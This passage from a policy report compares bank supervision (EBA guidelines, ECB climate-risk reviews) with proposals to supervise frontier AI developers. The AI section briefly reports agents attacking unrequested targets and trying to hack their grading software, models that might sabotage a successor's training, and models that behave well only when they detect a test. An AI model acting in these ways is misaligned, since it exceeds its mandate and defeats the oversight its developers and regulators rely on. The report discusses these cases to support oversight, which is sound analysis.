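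The EBA published common guidelines in December 2014, and supervisors began applying them in 2016. Later versions added Pillar 2 guidance and stress testing (2018) and a separate add-on for excessive leverage (2021). In a press release on the latest version, the EBA (2026) credits the guidelines with giving supervisors a common language and "ending supervisory disputes in cross-border colleges". The EBA is assessing its own work here, and it gives no figures. The ECB also took over supervision of the largest euro area banks in November 2014, which replaced several national supervisors with one and must have ended many disputes regardless of the guidelines.

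The EBA's *Guidelines for common procedures and methodologies for the supervisory review and evaluation* (2026), dated 26 June, apply from 1 January 2027. They are not law, but a national authority has to make every effort to follow them, and must tell the EBA whether it will comply and, if not, why.

Common scoring is the simplest of the tools. Every authority uses the same four grades, plus an F for a bank that is failing or likely to fail, and the guidelines describe what each grade should look like. They say supervisors should not treat these descriptions as a "mechanical checklist", and encourage them to use the whole scale and avoid "undue clustering". If nearly every bank gets a 2 or a 3, the scores look consistent but may hide real differences between banks.

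Supervisors should also develop benchmarks, which are their own estimates of the capital needed for a particular risk. A benchmark has to use the same time horizon and confidence level for every bank. Suppose the benchmark for interest rate risk is €180 million for both the imaginary bank and its twin. A team that wants to use €120 million then has to explain how its bank differs. Teams may adjust for a bank's business model, but they have to explain to the bank the principles behind their figures.

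Under the guidelines, supervisors should still take a bank's ICAAP figures into account if they are reliable. To count as reliable, the figures must be credible, comparable with other banks' figures and broken down by risk, and the bank must explain its main assumptions. The ECB has recently stopped using these figures directly. Authorities outside the euro area could follow the guidelines more literally, so the same ICAAP might carry more weight with the Polish supervisor than with the ECB.

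Supervisors can find outliers by comparing similar banks, but they cannot tell from the comparison whether the outlier or the rest of the group is wrong. The FSA mistakenly set aside the £7.1 billion figure for RBS, partly because the figures for other banks were much lower and it wanted to be consistent.

The remaining tool is a second team that checks the first team's decisions. The guidelines require "internal checks and balances", rules on who approves scores, and a procedure for staff who disagree. The ECB has had such reviewers for years, and Bobeică and Oprică found that most changes in judgement follow no common pattern, which is a reason to keep them. A second team that sees the files on both twins can ask why their scores differ. But it works mostly from what the first team wrote down, so it would probably miss a loan that nobody had examined.

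### What the 2026 guidelines change

The new text is 30% shorter. It lets supervisors reuse earlier work if a bank has not changed much, and it raises the maximum interval between full assessments of small, simple and stable banks from three years to five. This frees staff for riskier banks, but it also gives supervisors fewer chances to discover that the last assessment was wrong.

The guidelines also describe a common sequence for dealing with weaknesses, from discussion with the bank through recommendations and binding measures to penalties. Supervisors can skip steps, and no weakness automatically triggers a particular response, so two authorities could escalate at very different speeds. A bank's record of fixing problems now counts towards its governance score, which gives banks under either authority some reason to fix them promptly.

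The most useful change for a bank may be to the letter its supervisor sends the board, which must include a summary of the assessment, the important findings and the overall score. For the P2R, the supervisor must give reasons specific to the bank and name the main risks behind the figure, using common categories as far as possible. If part of the P2R covers poor controls, the letter should identify the weakness, and that part should last only until the bank has fixed it. The supervisor must also explain the P2G, including the main elements of the method used to set it and what may happen if the bank falls below it.

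Under the ECB's old method, a bank never saw how its P2R was divided among its risks. The imaginary bank could now learn that its property loans account for 1.1 points of its 1.9% and point out, for example, that half the property developers have already refinanced. Written reasons therefore help a bank correct the supervisor's errors about it. The bank still would not see its twin's letter, so only the supervisor can check whether it has treated the two alike.

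### Review and appeal

A euro area bank that disagrees with an ECB decision has one month to ask for an internal review. The Administrative Board of Review, a panel of five people who are not ECB staff, checks whether the decision followed the law and the proper procedure, and gives an opinion within two months. The Supervisory Board must consider the opinion but does not have to accept it.

The bank can also take the decision to the EU's General Court, whether or not it has asked for a review. Neither step automatically suspends the capital requirement. Judges can annul a decision, but they do not set a new requirement themselves, and they usually give supervisors wide latitude on technical questions. They are stricter about whether the supervisor examined the individual bank. In September 2020 the General Court annulled parts of the ECB's decisions on several French banks, including Société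 Générale, because the ECB had made them all deduct certain payment commitments from their capital without properly examining each bank's situation.

It is not always clear what a bank can challenge, because supervisors influence banks through meetings, letters and published guides as well as formal decisions. PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) points to a dispute between Banco Santander and the ECB over when an informal communication counts as a decision.

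Appeals also correct errors in only one direction. The imaginary bank might contest its 1.9%, but its twin has no reason to complain that 1.5% is too low. The twin's depositors cannot easily challenge the figure because they do not know how the supervisor reached it. A supervisor who wanted to avoid litigation would tend to set the lower figure.

### The ECB's review of its own guides

On the day the EBA published its guidelines, the ECB announced the results of a review of about 130 of its own guides, letters, reports and methodologies. It is dropping around 40 of them. Many were already out of date, such as letters from the pandemic and manuals from 2014, so the change is smaller than it looks.

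The more important part concerns the guides that remain. They were never binding, but banks often treated them as if they were. In a blog post about the review, quoted by Starling Insights, Supervisory Board vice-chair Frank Elderson wrote that a bank's departure from a guide "should not, in itself, trigger supervisory reaction". PwC Legal explain that a supervisory team that objects to a bank's practice should identify the risk the practice creates at that bank and connect its objection to the law.

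The ECB has also abandoned a draft guide on governance and risk culture, which had drawn more than 1,000 comments. It plans instead to publish a report in early 2027 on good practices at some banks, without telling other banks to adopt them. The statement that banks choose their own management buffer came from the same review.

How much freedom banks gain will depend on their supervisory teams. PwC Legal expects the guides to keep shaping discussions and comparisons between banks, and advises any bank that departs from a guide to record its reasons, its alternative and the evidence that the alternative works. A cautious bank may decide it is easier to follow the guide. If teams do rely less on the guides, they will have to rely more on their own judgement, which could make the twins' requirements differ more.

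### Alike, but not necessarily right

Tighter rules would bring the twins' requirements closer together, but a flawed rule can produce the same error at every bank. The FSA's simple matrix for concentration risk, for example, would have missed very large individual loans at any bank, not only at HBOS.

Banks can also arrange their business around a rule. Suppose supervisors agree to worsen a bank's score whenever it lends more than 10% of its capital to one borrower, which is €60 million for the imaginary bank. The bank could still lend €59 million to each of three property developers whose projects all depend on the same new railway line. A supervisor with discretion could object at once, but one bound by a strict rule could not object until the rule changed, and the EBA has taken three to five years to produce each new version of its guidelines.

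Agarwal, Morais and colleagues tested how much discretion is worth keeping. A simple formula based on banks' accounts predicted the banks' problems less well than examiners' ratings did, so the examiners must have noticed things that the accounts did not show. (The researchers left out more advanced algorithms because AI was improving too fast for the result to last.) Yet the examiners who departed furthest from the formula predicted no better than their colleagues. Reweighting the examiners' own component scores also predicted changes in loan performance better than the overall ratings they had chosen.

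This suggests leaving examiners free to judge each component while limiting how they combine the scores. That would probably improve ratings on average, but it would make some worse. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, its examiners gave it a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else, and they let the management score determine the overall rating, a 3. With equal weights, the average would have been 2.17, which rounds to 2, a healthy rating.

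## Climate risk: supervisory review of a risk with little loss data

Researchers have been able to test American examiners' ratings against what later happened to the banks' loans. They can't yet do much of this for climate risk, because banks have lost little money to it. In the ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022), a few banks reported that storms and floods had damaged branches or cash machines over the previous five years. The total cost was low, and insurance covered it.

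Supervisors divide climate risk into physical risk and transition risk. Physical risk is the damage from floods, droughts, heat and the like. Transition risk is the loss a bank could suffer as the economy moves away from fossil fuels, for example if a carbon tax bankrupts a cement maker. The ECB treats both as causes of ordinary risks rather than as a separate category, so a flood that makes homeowners default counts as credit risk.

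### Floods, carbon prices and missing probabilities

Suppose the imaginary bank has €200 million of mortgages in one river valley, where a severe flood would cost it €30 million. The expected loss is €150,000 a year if such a flood comes once in 200 years on average, and €600,000 a year if it comes once in 50. Sixty years of local records without a severe flood would not show which rate is right, because such a run has a 74% chance of occurring at the lower rate and a 30% chance at the higher one, and because the records come from a time when the climate was cooler.

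Transition risk is even harder to estimate. Suppose the bank has lent €300 million to power companies that burn coal and gas, and would recover half of any loan that defaults. If governments raise carbon prices gradually, perhaps an extra 2% of these loans default and the bank loses €3 million. If they raise them abruptly, perhaps an extra 20% default and it loses €30 million. Elsewhere in its ICAAP, the bank estimates a loss that it would exceed in only one year in a thousand. For transition risk, it has two scenarios and no agreed probability for either, so any confidence level it attached to these losses would be a guess.

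The scenarios themselves may be wrong. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee argued that many supervisory stress tests rely on flawed economic research (openparliament.ca). One well-known model, DICE, assumes that damage rises with the square of warming. If one degree costs 0.2% of output, four degrees would cost 3.2%, with no sudden jump. The model also assumes that warming won't affect industries that aren't exposed to the weather.

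The witness was a critic, but supervisors' own estimates have also changed a great deal. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, produces scenarios that many banks use. Elderson (2025), in *Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks*, reports that the NGFS's latest estimate of the global output lost if climate action falters is three times its estimates of a few years earlier. A bank that faithfully used the older scenarios would now seem to have been complacent.

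A bank can fairly object to being asked for capital today against losses in the 2040s. A five-year business loan made today will be repaid long before then, and the ICAAP normally projects a bank's accounts about three years ahead. The bank could reasonably say that it will stop lending to vulnerable firms when the danger gets closer. This objection is weaker for thirty-year mortgages, and the price of a house can fall as soon as insurers stop covering it, even if no flood has happened.

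### The banks mark themselves

In November 2020 the ECB published a guide with 13 expectations on climate and environmental risks. Among other things, the guide expected banks to work out how these risks could affect their business, make the board responsible for them, consider them when granting loans, and quantify them in the ICAAP. Early in 2021 the ECB asked 112 banks to rate their own practices against the guide.

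The ECB's *The state of climate and environmental risk management in the banking sector* (2021) reports that the banks rated 90% of their practices as only partly or not at all in line with the expectations. This is surprisingly candid, given how often supervisors have complained of bias in banks' self-assessments. The banks probably had little to lose by admitting shortfalls, since the subject was new, nearly every bank was behind, and no capital requirement depended on the answer. A bank that claimed to comply would also have had to show its supervisors how.

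The banks were less reliable about the size of the risk. Only about half expected it to affect them materially in the short to medium term. Elderson (2021), in *How well are European banks managing their climate-related and environmental risks?*, wrote that none of the banks that called the risk immaterial had adequately assessed it, and some had not tried to. In 2022 another 21 banks reported no material exposure, and the ECB again found that none had fully covered its main portfolios and types of risk. By 2025 more than 90% of banks considered the risk material.

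The ECB thinks better assessments largely explain the change. In 2022, banks that made quantitative, forward-looking assessments were more likely to find a material risk, which is some evidence for this view. But the ECB believed the risk was material and also judged whether each assessment was good enough, so banks could see that finding a material risk would end the dispute. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how large the risk is.

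### A stress test and a look at client files

The ECB followed up in 2022 with two exercises, one of which was a stress test. Sustainable Investor's *ECB Climate Stress Tests Find Bank Practices Lacking* reported that the test covered 104 banks and that 41 of them projected losses. Those projected losses totalled about €70 billion from a flood, a drought and heatwave, and a disorderly three-year transition.

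The ECB said this figure significantly understated the risk. The scenarios assumed that the economy would keep growing, the banks' models captured climate only crudely, and supervisors had not corrected the results as they would in an ordinary test. The test also covered only about a third of the 41 banks' exposures. About 59% of all participating banks had no climate stress test of their own. Of those that did, only 19% used it when deciding on loans.

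The other exercise, reported in the ECB's *Walking the talk* (2022), covered 107 large banks and went further than most reviews of bank documents. Supervisors scored the quality of each bank's practices, how much of its business they covered, and whether the bank followed them. To check whether it did, they picked large clients that seemed exposed, asked for the files, and compared the bank's actions with its policies. The ECB's 2020 study of ICAAPs had taken documents at face value.

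The results depended heavily on which of these questions supervisors asked. More than 85% of the banks had at least basic practices in most areas, meaning they had made a first map of their exposures, assigned responsibilities, chosen some indicators and written a rough plan for at least part of the risk. But 96% had blind spots, and 55% had devised practices but not implemented them properly. A review of policies alone would not have shown that some banks had declared the relevant clients out of scope, or had ignored information they had about a client's climate risk when deciding on the loan.

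### What the climate figures looked like

By 2022 roughly three-quarters of banks described climate risk in their ICAAPs, but only about a fifth had estimated its effect on their capital. Those that did typically estimated how a carbon price or a flood would change the chance that borrowers default, or the bank's losses if they did. Only a handful set capital aside specifically for climate risk. Some others included it in their management buffer until they had better data, and one made a large provision for expected loan losses.

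The underlying data were often estimates. In the stress test, 65% of banks had to use proxies, such as the year of construction, for the energy ratings of buildings securing their loans. The ECB also found banks using outside estimates of energy ratings when they had the actual certificates on file.

Banks also reported different emissions for the same company. The spread was wide for "Scope 3" emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers and have 15 components. Commercial data providers also disagreed, so two banks could buy data in good faith and reach different views of the same borrower. Supervisors ordinarily deal with an odd figure by comparing the bank with its peers, but this helps little when the peers' figures are also guesses.

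The long-range projections were even weaker. Banks estimated their loan losses up to 2050 under an orderly transition, a late and abrupt one, and a "hot house world" with no new climate policy. The combined projections for all three lay between about 0.15% and 0.2% of performing loans. Some banks projected losses that rose over the three decades, while others projected large losses in the first decade that then levelled off or reversed. Such different scenarios seem unlikely to produce nearly the same losses, and the ECB found that many credit models barely reacted to the climate shocks.

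Banks also assumed that they could limit their losses by lending less to electricity and energy companies. They projected about half as much of this lending in the hot house scenario as in the orderly one. As in the 2026 geopolitical test, such plans may fail if every bank tries them at once. The ECB treated the thirty-year figures only as a rough guide to direction, and they don't seem reliable enough for more than that.

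### Three deadlines and a moving standard

After the review, banks received letters listing an average of about 25 shortcomings each, with bank-specific deadlines for fixing them. The ECB (2022) also set common minimum deadlines, though it allowed exceptions. By March 2023, banks were to have fully assessed which climate and environmental risks were material to them. By the end of 2023, they were to include those risks in their strategy, governance and risk management. By the end of 2024, they were to meet all the expectations, including fully integrating the risks into stress tests and the ICAAP.

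| Stage | Result | What the result measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 self-assessment | Banks rated about 10% of their practices as better than partly in line | The banks' own opinion |
| 2022 review | No practices at 25% of banks, basic at 54%, emerging at 18%, leading at 3% | Quality of practices, on at least some exposures |
| March 2023 deadline | 28 binding decisions for falling short | A sound assessment of which risks were material |
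| End-2023 deadline | Binding decisions for 9 banks | The basic elements of strategy, governance and risk management |
| End of 2024 | No practices at 5% of banks, basic at 17%, emerging at 22%, leading at 56% | The same scale as in 2022 |

If each of the 28 decisions went to a different bank, about a quarter of the banks missed the first deadline badly enough to receive one, and about one in twelve missed the second. The 2022 percentages, which come from Elderson's 2025 article, seem inconsistent with the review's finding that more than 85% of banks had at least basic practices in most areas. The ECB probably combined the scores for different areas differently in each case.

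The rise in leading practices from 3% to 56% is impressive, but "leading" means what was advanced in 2022, because the ECB kept that year's definitions to measure progress. A bank also earns the label if it applies the practice to only some of its exposures. For example, a bank that models flood risk very well for its Dutch mortgages but ignores it for its Spanish ones could count as leading.

The original target for the end of 2024 was full alignment with every expectation, and the chart does not show how many banks met it. Most banks missed it in their ICAAPs. Elderson reported in July 2025 that three-quarters of banks had yet to cover all their material climate and nature risks in the ICAAP, and that only a third explicitly included climate in their capital plans. Yet when he discussed the final deadline, he counted banks that lacked the "foundational elements", and said that number had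 fallen further. Enforcing a lower standard first is sensible when methods are immature, but it means a bank could escape enforcement while still falling well short of what the ECB had asked for in 2022.

### Penalties for missing an assessment

Of the 28 decisions after the first deadline, 22 threatened periodic penalty payments. In November 2025, the ECB ordered ABANCA, a Spanish bank, to pay €187,650 in such penalties for not sufficiently assessing and documenting which risks were material (ECB, 2025). Jones Day calls this the first such penalty that the ECB disclosed for climate risk. The bank missed its deadline of 31 March 2024 by 65 days, according to ESG Post's *ECB fines ABANCA for failure to assess climate and environmental risks*.

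In February 2026 the ECB (2026) imposed a much larger penalty, €7,551,050, on Crédit Agricole for missing a deadline of 31 May 2024 by 75 days. The penalties work out at roughly €2,900 a day for ABANCA and €100,700 a day for Crédit Agricole. The ECB takes account of a bank's daily turnover as well as the seriousness and length of the breach, so a large bank pays much more for a similar delay.

Both penalties concerned the first and most basic step, not bad loans or too little capital. They came more than nineteen months after the missed deadlines and about five years after the guide. The threat of a daily charge probably had more effect than the payments, because it gives managers a reason to finish sooner. The number of banks without the basics did fall sharply.

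### The add-on that stayed in the background

In 2021 Elderson wrote that climate risk would "eventually influence" banks' Pillar 2 requirements. The ECB then ruled out any direct capital effect from the 2022 stress test, including on P2G. It also decided not to turn the findings of its wider review into capital requirements for all banks, and instead imposed binding qualitative measures on more than 30 of them.

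The 2022 exercises changed a small number of banks' scores in the supervisory review. Under the method of the time, those scores influenced the P2R, so climate risk may have indirectly raised a few banks' requirements. The ECB did not publish the number of banks or the amounts, and it does not appear to have announced a separate climate add-on like the one for loans to heavily indebted companies. The ECB put pressure on banks mainly through letters, deadlines, qualitative measures and the threat of penalties.

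This restraint was probably right, given the quality of the numbers. If the imaginary bank's supervisor had to choose between a €3 million and a €30 million add-on for its power companies, the decision would depend almost entirely on a view about future carbon policy. The drawback is that a bank's climate estimate barely affects how much capital it must hold, especially under the ECB's new method.

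### Whether this is a supervisor's business

Supporters argue that a supervisor who ignored climate risk would be neglecting the job. Insurance Journal's *ECB Amends Bank Capital Reviews to Reflect Extreme Weather Risks* (2025) quotes Irene Heemskerk, who heads the ECB's climate centre, as saying that banks have to manage the risk "regardless of any political wind that goes around". *From charting the course to staying the course* (Elderson, 2025) points out that the Basel Committee's core principles for supervision have referred explicitly to climate risk since 2024. It also cites an NGFS scenario in which extreme weather reduces euro area output by up to 5% within five years. The scenario is not a forecast, but Pillar 2 is meant to address severe scenarios like this one.

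The opposing worry is that supervisors will use their powers over bank safety to pursue climate policy, which is a job for elected governments. The ECB's choice of evidence gives some support to this worry. To pick clients for its 2022 interviews, it compared companies' production plans with a path to net zero emissions by 2050. One example was a power company that had added coal capacity and had no firm plans to build anything else before 2025. The ECB considered such companies riskier because new policies were more likely to hurt them.

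That is true only if governments adopt the policies. If they don't, the company may repay its loan in full, and a bank that turned it away will have lost the business without becoming safer. The ECB could answer that banks should be able to survive abrupt policies even if they are unlikely. This justifies making a bank measure its exposure and limit it if it is large, but it is a much weaker reason to want every bank's lending to follow a particular path to net zero.

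In the EU, legislators have largely settled the legal question. The revised Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to plan for the risks of the transition to climate neutrality by 2050 and requires supervisors to check those plans. The ECB said it would start with informal talks and wait until 2027 to assess the plans formally.

Britain and the United States have gone in opposite directions. The Bank of England consulted banks and insurers in 2025 on managing physical and transition risks, and in December the PRA replaced its 2019 expectations with more detailed ones. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve and the other federal banking agencies withdrew the climate principles they had issued for large banks in 2023, saying their general standards already required banks to manage all material risks.

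The American position is similar to the ECB's on paper, because the ECB also says that climate risk belongs to the ordinary risk categories. But the European experience suggests that general duties were not enough. In 2019, before the ECB's guide, fewer than a quarter of euro area banks had considered how climate and nature risks affected their risk management, though the law already required them to manage all material risks. An American supervisor might reply that the banks were right to prioritize other work.

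### Measurement, documents and loans

The ECB's supporters can point to changes in what banks measure. In 2022, 41% of banks included climate in their stress tests, and by 2025 all did. Fewer than a fifth had climate indicators in their risk appetite statements in 2021, whereas all have now defined such indicators. Elderson also reports that banks use stress tests of physical risk to decide where to collect better data. These skills take years to build, which is a good reason to start before the losses occur.

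Environmental Defence (2025), a Canadian environmental group, argues that a decade of work by supervisors' networks and voluntary bank alliances has produced more information about climate risk without meaningful action, while banks have kept financing fossil fuels. This criticism is partly about a different goal from the supervisor's, which is to keep banks safe. A bank can lend to an oil company on short terms, with good collateral, and still be safe.

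But the ECB's own findings support some of the criticism. In 2022 it found that most banks took a "wait-and-see approach", and that even when banks set concrete limits, these often had no effect on their existing exposures. About half were starting to consider climate when pricing loans or valuing collateral, though some did little more than discount green mortgages. In October 2025 Elderson said that even banks with risk indicators for their property lending did not consistently link them to any action.

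The review produced measurements of climate risk and a great many documents, but there is little evidence that it changed lending. The ECB's main measure of progress counts practices, and a bank can improve its practices without turning down a loan or charging more for one. A better test would use loan records, as the study of the 2020 capital relief did, to compare how much the same companies borrowed from banks under binding climate decisions and from other banks, before and after those decisions. Researchers would have to account for the ECB having chosen the slowest banks. For companies in flood zones, they would also need to look at the price and length of loans as well as their size.

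## The argument for reviewing AI developers as banks are reviewed

As with climate risk, regulators have few past losses from which to learn about severe AI risks. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Wills sees this as a reason for governments to supervise frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, much as they supervise banks.

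### Access, discretion and a team for each company

The supervisors Wills proposes could read internal documents, observe meetings, question employees at any level and ask for more data without opening a formal investigation. They would have discretion to offer informal advice, require changes to a system, delay its release or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. The law would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Wills expects supervisors to start by spreading good safety practices among developers, and to do more if they find serious risks.

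This combination of powers grew out of bank supervision. Wills thinks it suits any industry where private firms know more than the government and fixed rules soon go out of date. The Basel Committee's original case for Pillar 2 was similar. The drawbacks he lists are also familiar from banking: arbitrary decisions, uncertainty for firms, and supervisors who become too deferential to an industry that pays much better. Supervisors' files would also attract hackers.

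The full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision should be used only where no other kind of regulation would work, the aim is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that aim. The banking evidence bears mainly on the last condition.

In an online essay that builds on Wills's work, Michael Bennett proposes a more intensive version called dedicated continuous supervision. Supervisors would receive information continuously instead of at fixed inspections, and each large developer would have its own supervisory team. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight most important American bank holding companies.

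Bennett finds this arrangement only in finance and nuclear power, and thinks finance is the better guide. Nuclear inspectors need offices at the plant because the dangers there are physical, but supervisors can examine a bank or an AI developer mostly through records and conversations. Large banks are also very complex, can get into trouble quickly and have a history of gaming predictable rules. Bennett warns that the arrangement may exist partly for political reasons, so its existence doesn't prove that it works.

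He proposes that AI supervisors first review a developer's process for managing risk, then investigate the risk itself if something looks wrong, for example by trying to reproduce a surprising test result. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors concentrated on process, suggests that starting with process can be dangerous.

### What the argument assumes

Wills and Bennett defend supervision in general. The argument for copying Pillar 2, in which the reviewer starts from the firm's own assessment, depends on more specific assumptions.

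| Premise | Evidence from banking |
|---|---|
| The firm knows its risks best | Banks usually have the best information, but they can gain by understating what they find |
| Having to write the risks down improves the firm's conduct | Banks' documents improved, but few banks let the figures affect loan prices or pay |
| A reviewer can tell a sound assessment from a hollow one | The ECB could when it opened client files, but the FSA thought HBOS's assessment was one of the better ones |
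| The reviewer holds a graduated sanction | Supervisors have one, and can adjust a capital requirement by a hundredth of a percentage point |
| The sanction changes behaviour | Add-ons reduced lending in some studies, but closer scrutiny has better evidence of making loans safer |
| Judgements are consistent enough to be fair | American examiners rated banks differently on the same scale, even within one agency |
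| The method works where nobody can estimate the losses | Banks measured climate risk more, but there is little evidence that they changed their lending |

The most important premise is that reviewers can recognise a hollow assessment. A regulator could tolerate some inconsistency, but reviewers who can't recognise hollow assessments will apply even a well-designed sanction to the wrong firms.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, conceded part of the problem. He noted that Anthropic's model cards (documents describing a model) and risk reports ran to hundreds of pages, but added that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report can be incomplete. Many banks' capital adequacy statements were also long but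 incomplete.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators start with broad principles, as Pillar 2 did, closely oversee how developers meet them, and add more specific rules over time. This assumes that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules. The assumption seems plausible but was only partly true of the ECB, whose supervisors often distrusted banks' figures and struggled to produce better ones. Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

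### How AI developers differ from banks

A bank can express most of its risks as losses in euros, so the imaginary bank could add €300 million of credit risk to €200 million of interest rate risk. Suppose an AI developer finds that its new model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks and ignores a safety instruction in three trials out of a thousand. Nobody knows how to add these results together, or how high either must be before the model is too dangerous to use.

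Bennett replies that the lack of an agreed measure strengthens the case for flexible supervision, because fixed rules need one even more. Bank supervisors also score things that have no natural unit, such as governance. But bias is much harder to prove without a common unit. The ECB could recalculate banks' risk-weighted assets, an agreed quantity, and show that large banks had undercounted them. The imaginary developer's reviewer might only be able to say that the tests looked too easy.

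AI also changes much faster than banking. The figures behind a bank's capital requirement can be almost two years old, and a developer could replace its best model more than once in that time. Wills and Bennett both argue that this speed favours supervision, because an official with discretion can respond to a new danger without waiting for a new rule. The official must still learn of the danger in time, so Bennett insists on continuous information, some of it from automated monitoring.

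Finding supervisors who understand the technology may be harder than giving them powers. Wills suggests that governments can attract some of them by offering the chance to do public service with real authority, even if they can't match industry salaries. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier, so teams as large as the Federal Reserve's would require only 45 to 120 people in total. Fees on the companies could pay for them. To keep supervisors independent, Wills would move them to a different company at least every five years and make them wait several years before working for one they had supervised. That is a lot to ask of a specialist with only a handful of possible employers in the industry.

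The small number of companies also makes comparison difficult. The ECB can compare one bank's estimate with those of a hundred others. A reviewer with four developers can see that one developer's estimate is unusual, but has little basis for deciding whether it is wrong or the other three have made the same mistake. However, a reviewer can give every developer's model the same test and repeat it a thousand times, whereas a bank supervisor can't rerun a recession to check a bank's forecast.

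Outside testers have often examined AI models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this can be too late. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are working against their developers, thinks some of the worst dangers could arise while a developer is still using a model internally. A model with goals its developer did not intend might, for example, try to corrupt the training of its successor. A recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so tests shortly before release could not have caught it. In Brittney Ball's account, a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their performance.

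On this point banking is a better model than product approval. Bank supervisors oversee the whole institution throughout the year, without waiting for it to launch a product. Wills wants AI supervisors to learn what capabilities a developer hasn't announced and how it uses its own models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly proposes that laws cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses.

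An AI model may also detect that it is being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Apollo Research lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, as one of three main limitations of testing only the final version of a model.

Banks prepare for inspections too, but their managers know what they have changed. If a model behaves well only when its inputs look like a test, its developer may be as misled as the regulator. That would undermine the premise that the firm knows its own risks best.

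The best response is probably to rely less on staged tests and more on records of what models do in ordinary use, much as a bank inspector examines loan files. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, says in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, that tests of a model's responses can show whether it can do something dangerous. To judge the whole system, a tester may also need to see its instructions, tools, permissions, safety controls and activity logs. Even then, a serious failure might occur only under a combination of circumstances that nobody tested.

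### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, citing bank supervision as a precedent. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

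Julie Andersen Hill, a banking expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that the September proposal left out the powers that make bank supervisors effective. Supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out its managers or close it, whereas Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill said the evaluators would look a lot like an internal compliance department if the developer also chose them, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions. Apollo Research has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings don't influence a developer's decisions.

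Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly answers Hill by outlining legislation with government powers. He opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe the main provisions:

- Developers would assess every frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
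- Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would check models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators with employee-like access would check that safety practices worked as described.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.
- A qualified agency would hold back models that reached set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

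Parts of this would strengthen existing state laws such as California's SB 53. The power to block a training run provides the force that Hill found missing, but it is closer to shutting down one of a bank's business lines than to raising the bank's capital requirement by a tenth of a percentage point. A regulator would still need a milder measure for ordinary weaknesses.

The waiting period would give reviewers some time, but not much by banking standards. The ECB's full review used to take up to 14 months, roughly five to seven times as long as the waiting period. Anthropic already follows a voluntary waiting period of 14 days, according to Parekh.

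American regulators have been limiting examiners' discretion in banking itself. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that they recently made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of a bank. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to reverse the change, partly because banks face new risks from AI.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because, he argued, it imposes fixed costs that large developers can absorb but startups can't afford. (Wills worries about a different kind of capture, in which supervisors go easy on the firms they oversee.) Sacks also argued that these costs would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue for a developer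 earning $20 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million. Hill, who does not support Amodei's September plan, also said that continuous bank supervision is expensive and may entrench large firms.

Sacks also disagrees with Amodei more broadly. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

Regulators could reduce the cost by exempting small companies, much as European supervisors examine small, simple banks less often. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover only large developers, so a startup adapting someone else's model would not need its own team of evaluators. But as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain. The exemption would leave many of those models unsupervised.

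Anthropic might well benefit from rules that burden its smaller rivals. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the threshold, but it does not make the rules wrong. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though a federal law would normally still need the signature of President Trump, whom Sacks advises.

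## The EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models compared with bank review

The *EU AI Act* (2024) already requires developers to assess the risks of their most capable general-purpose AI models, which it calls models "with systemic risk", and lets a public authority check the result. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes that such a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

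### What developers must write down

Article 55 gives these developers four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, including risks from the model's development;
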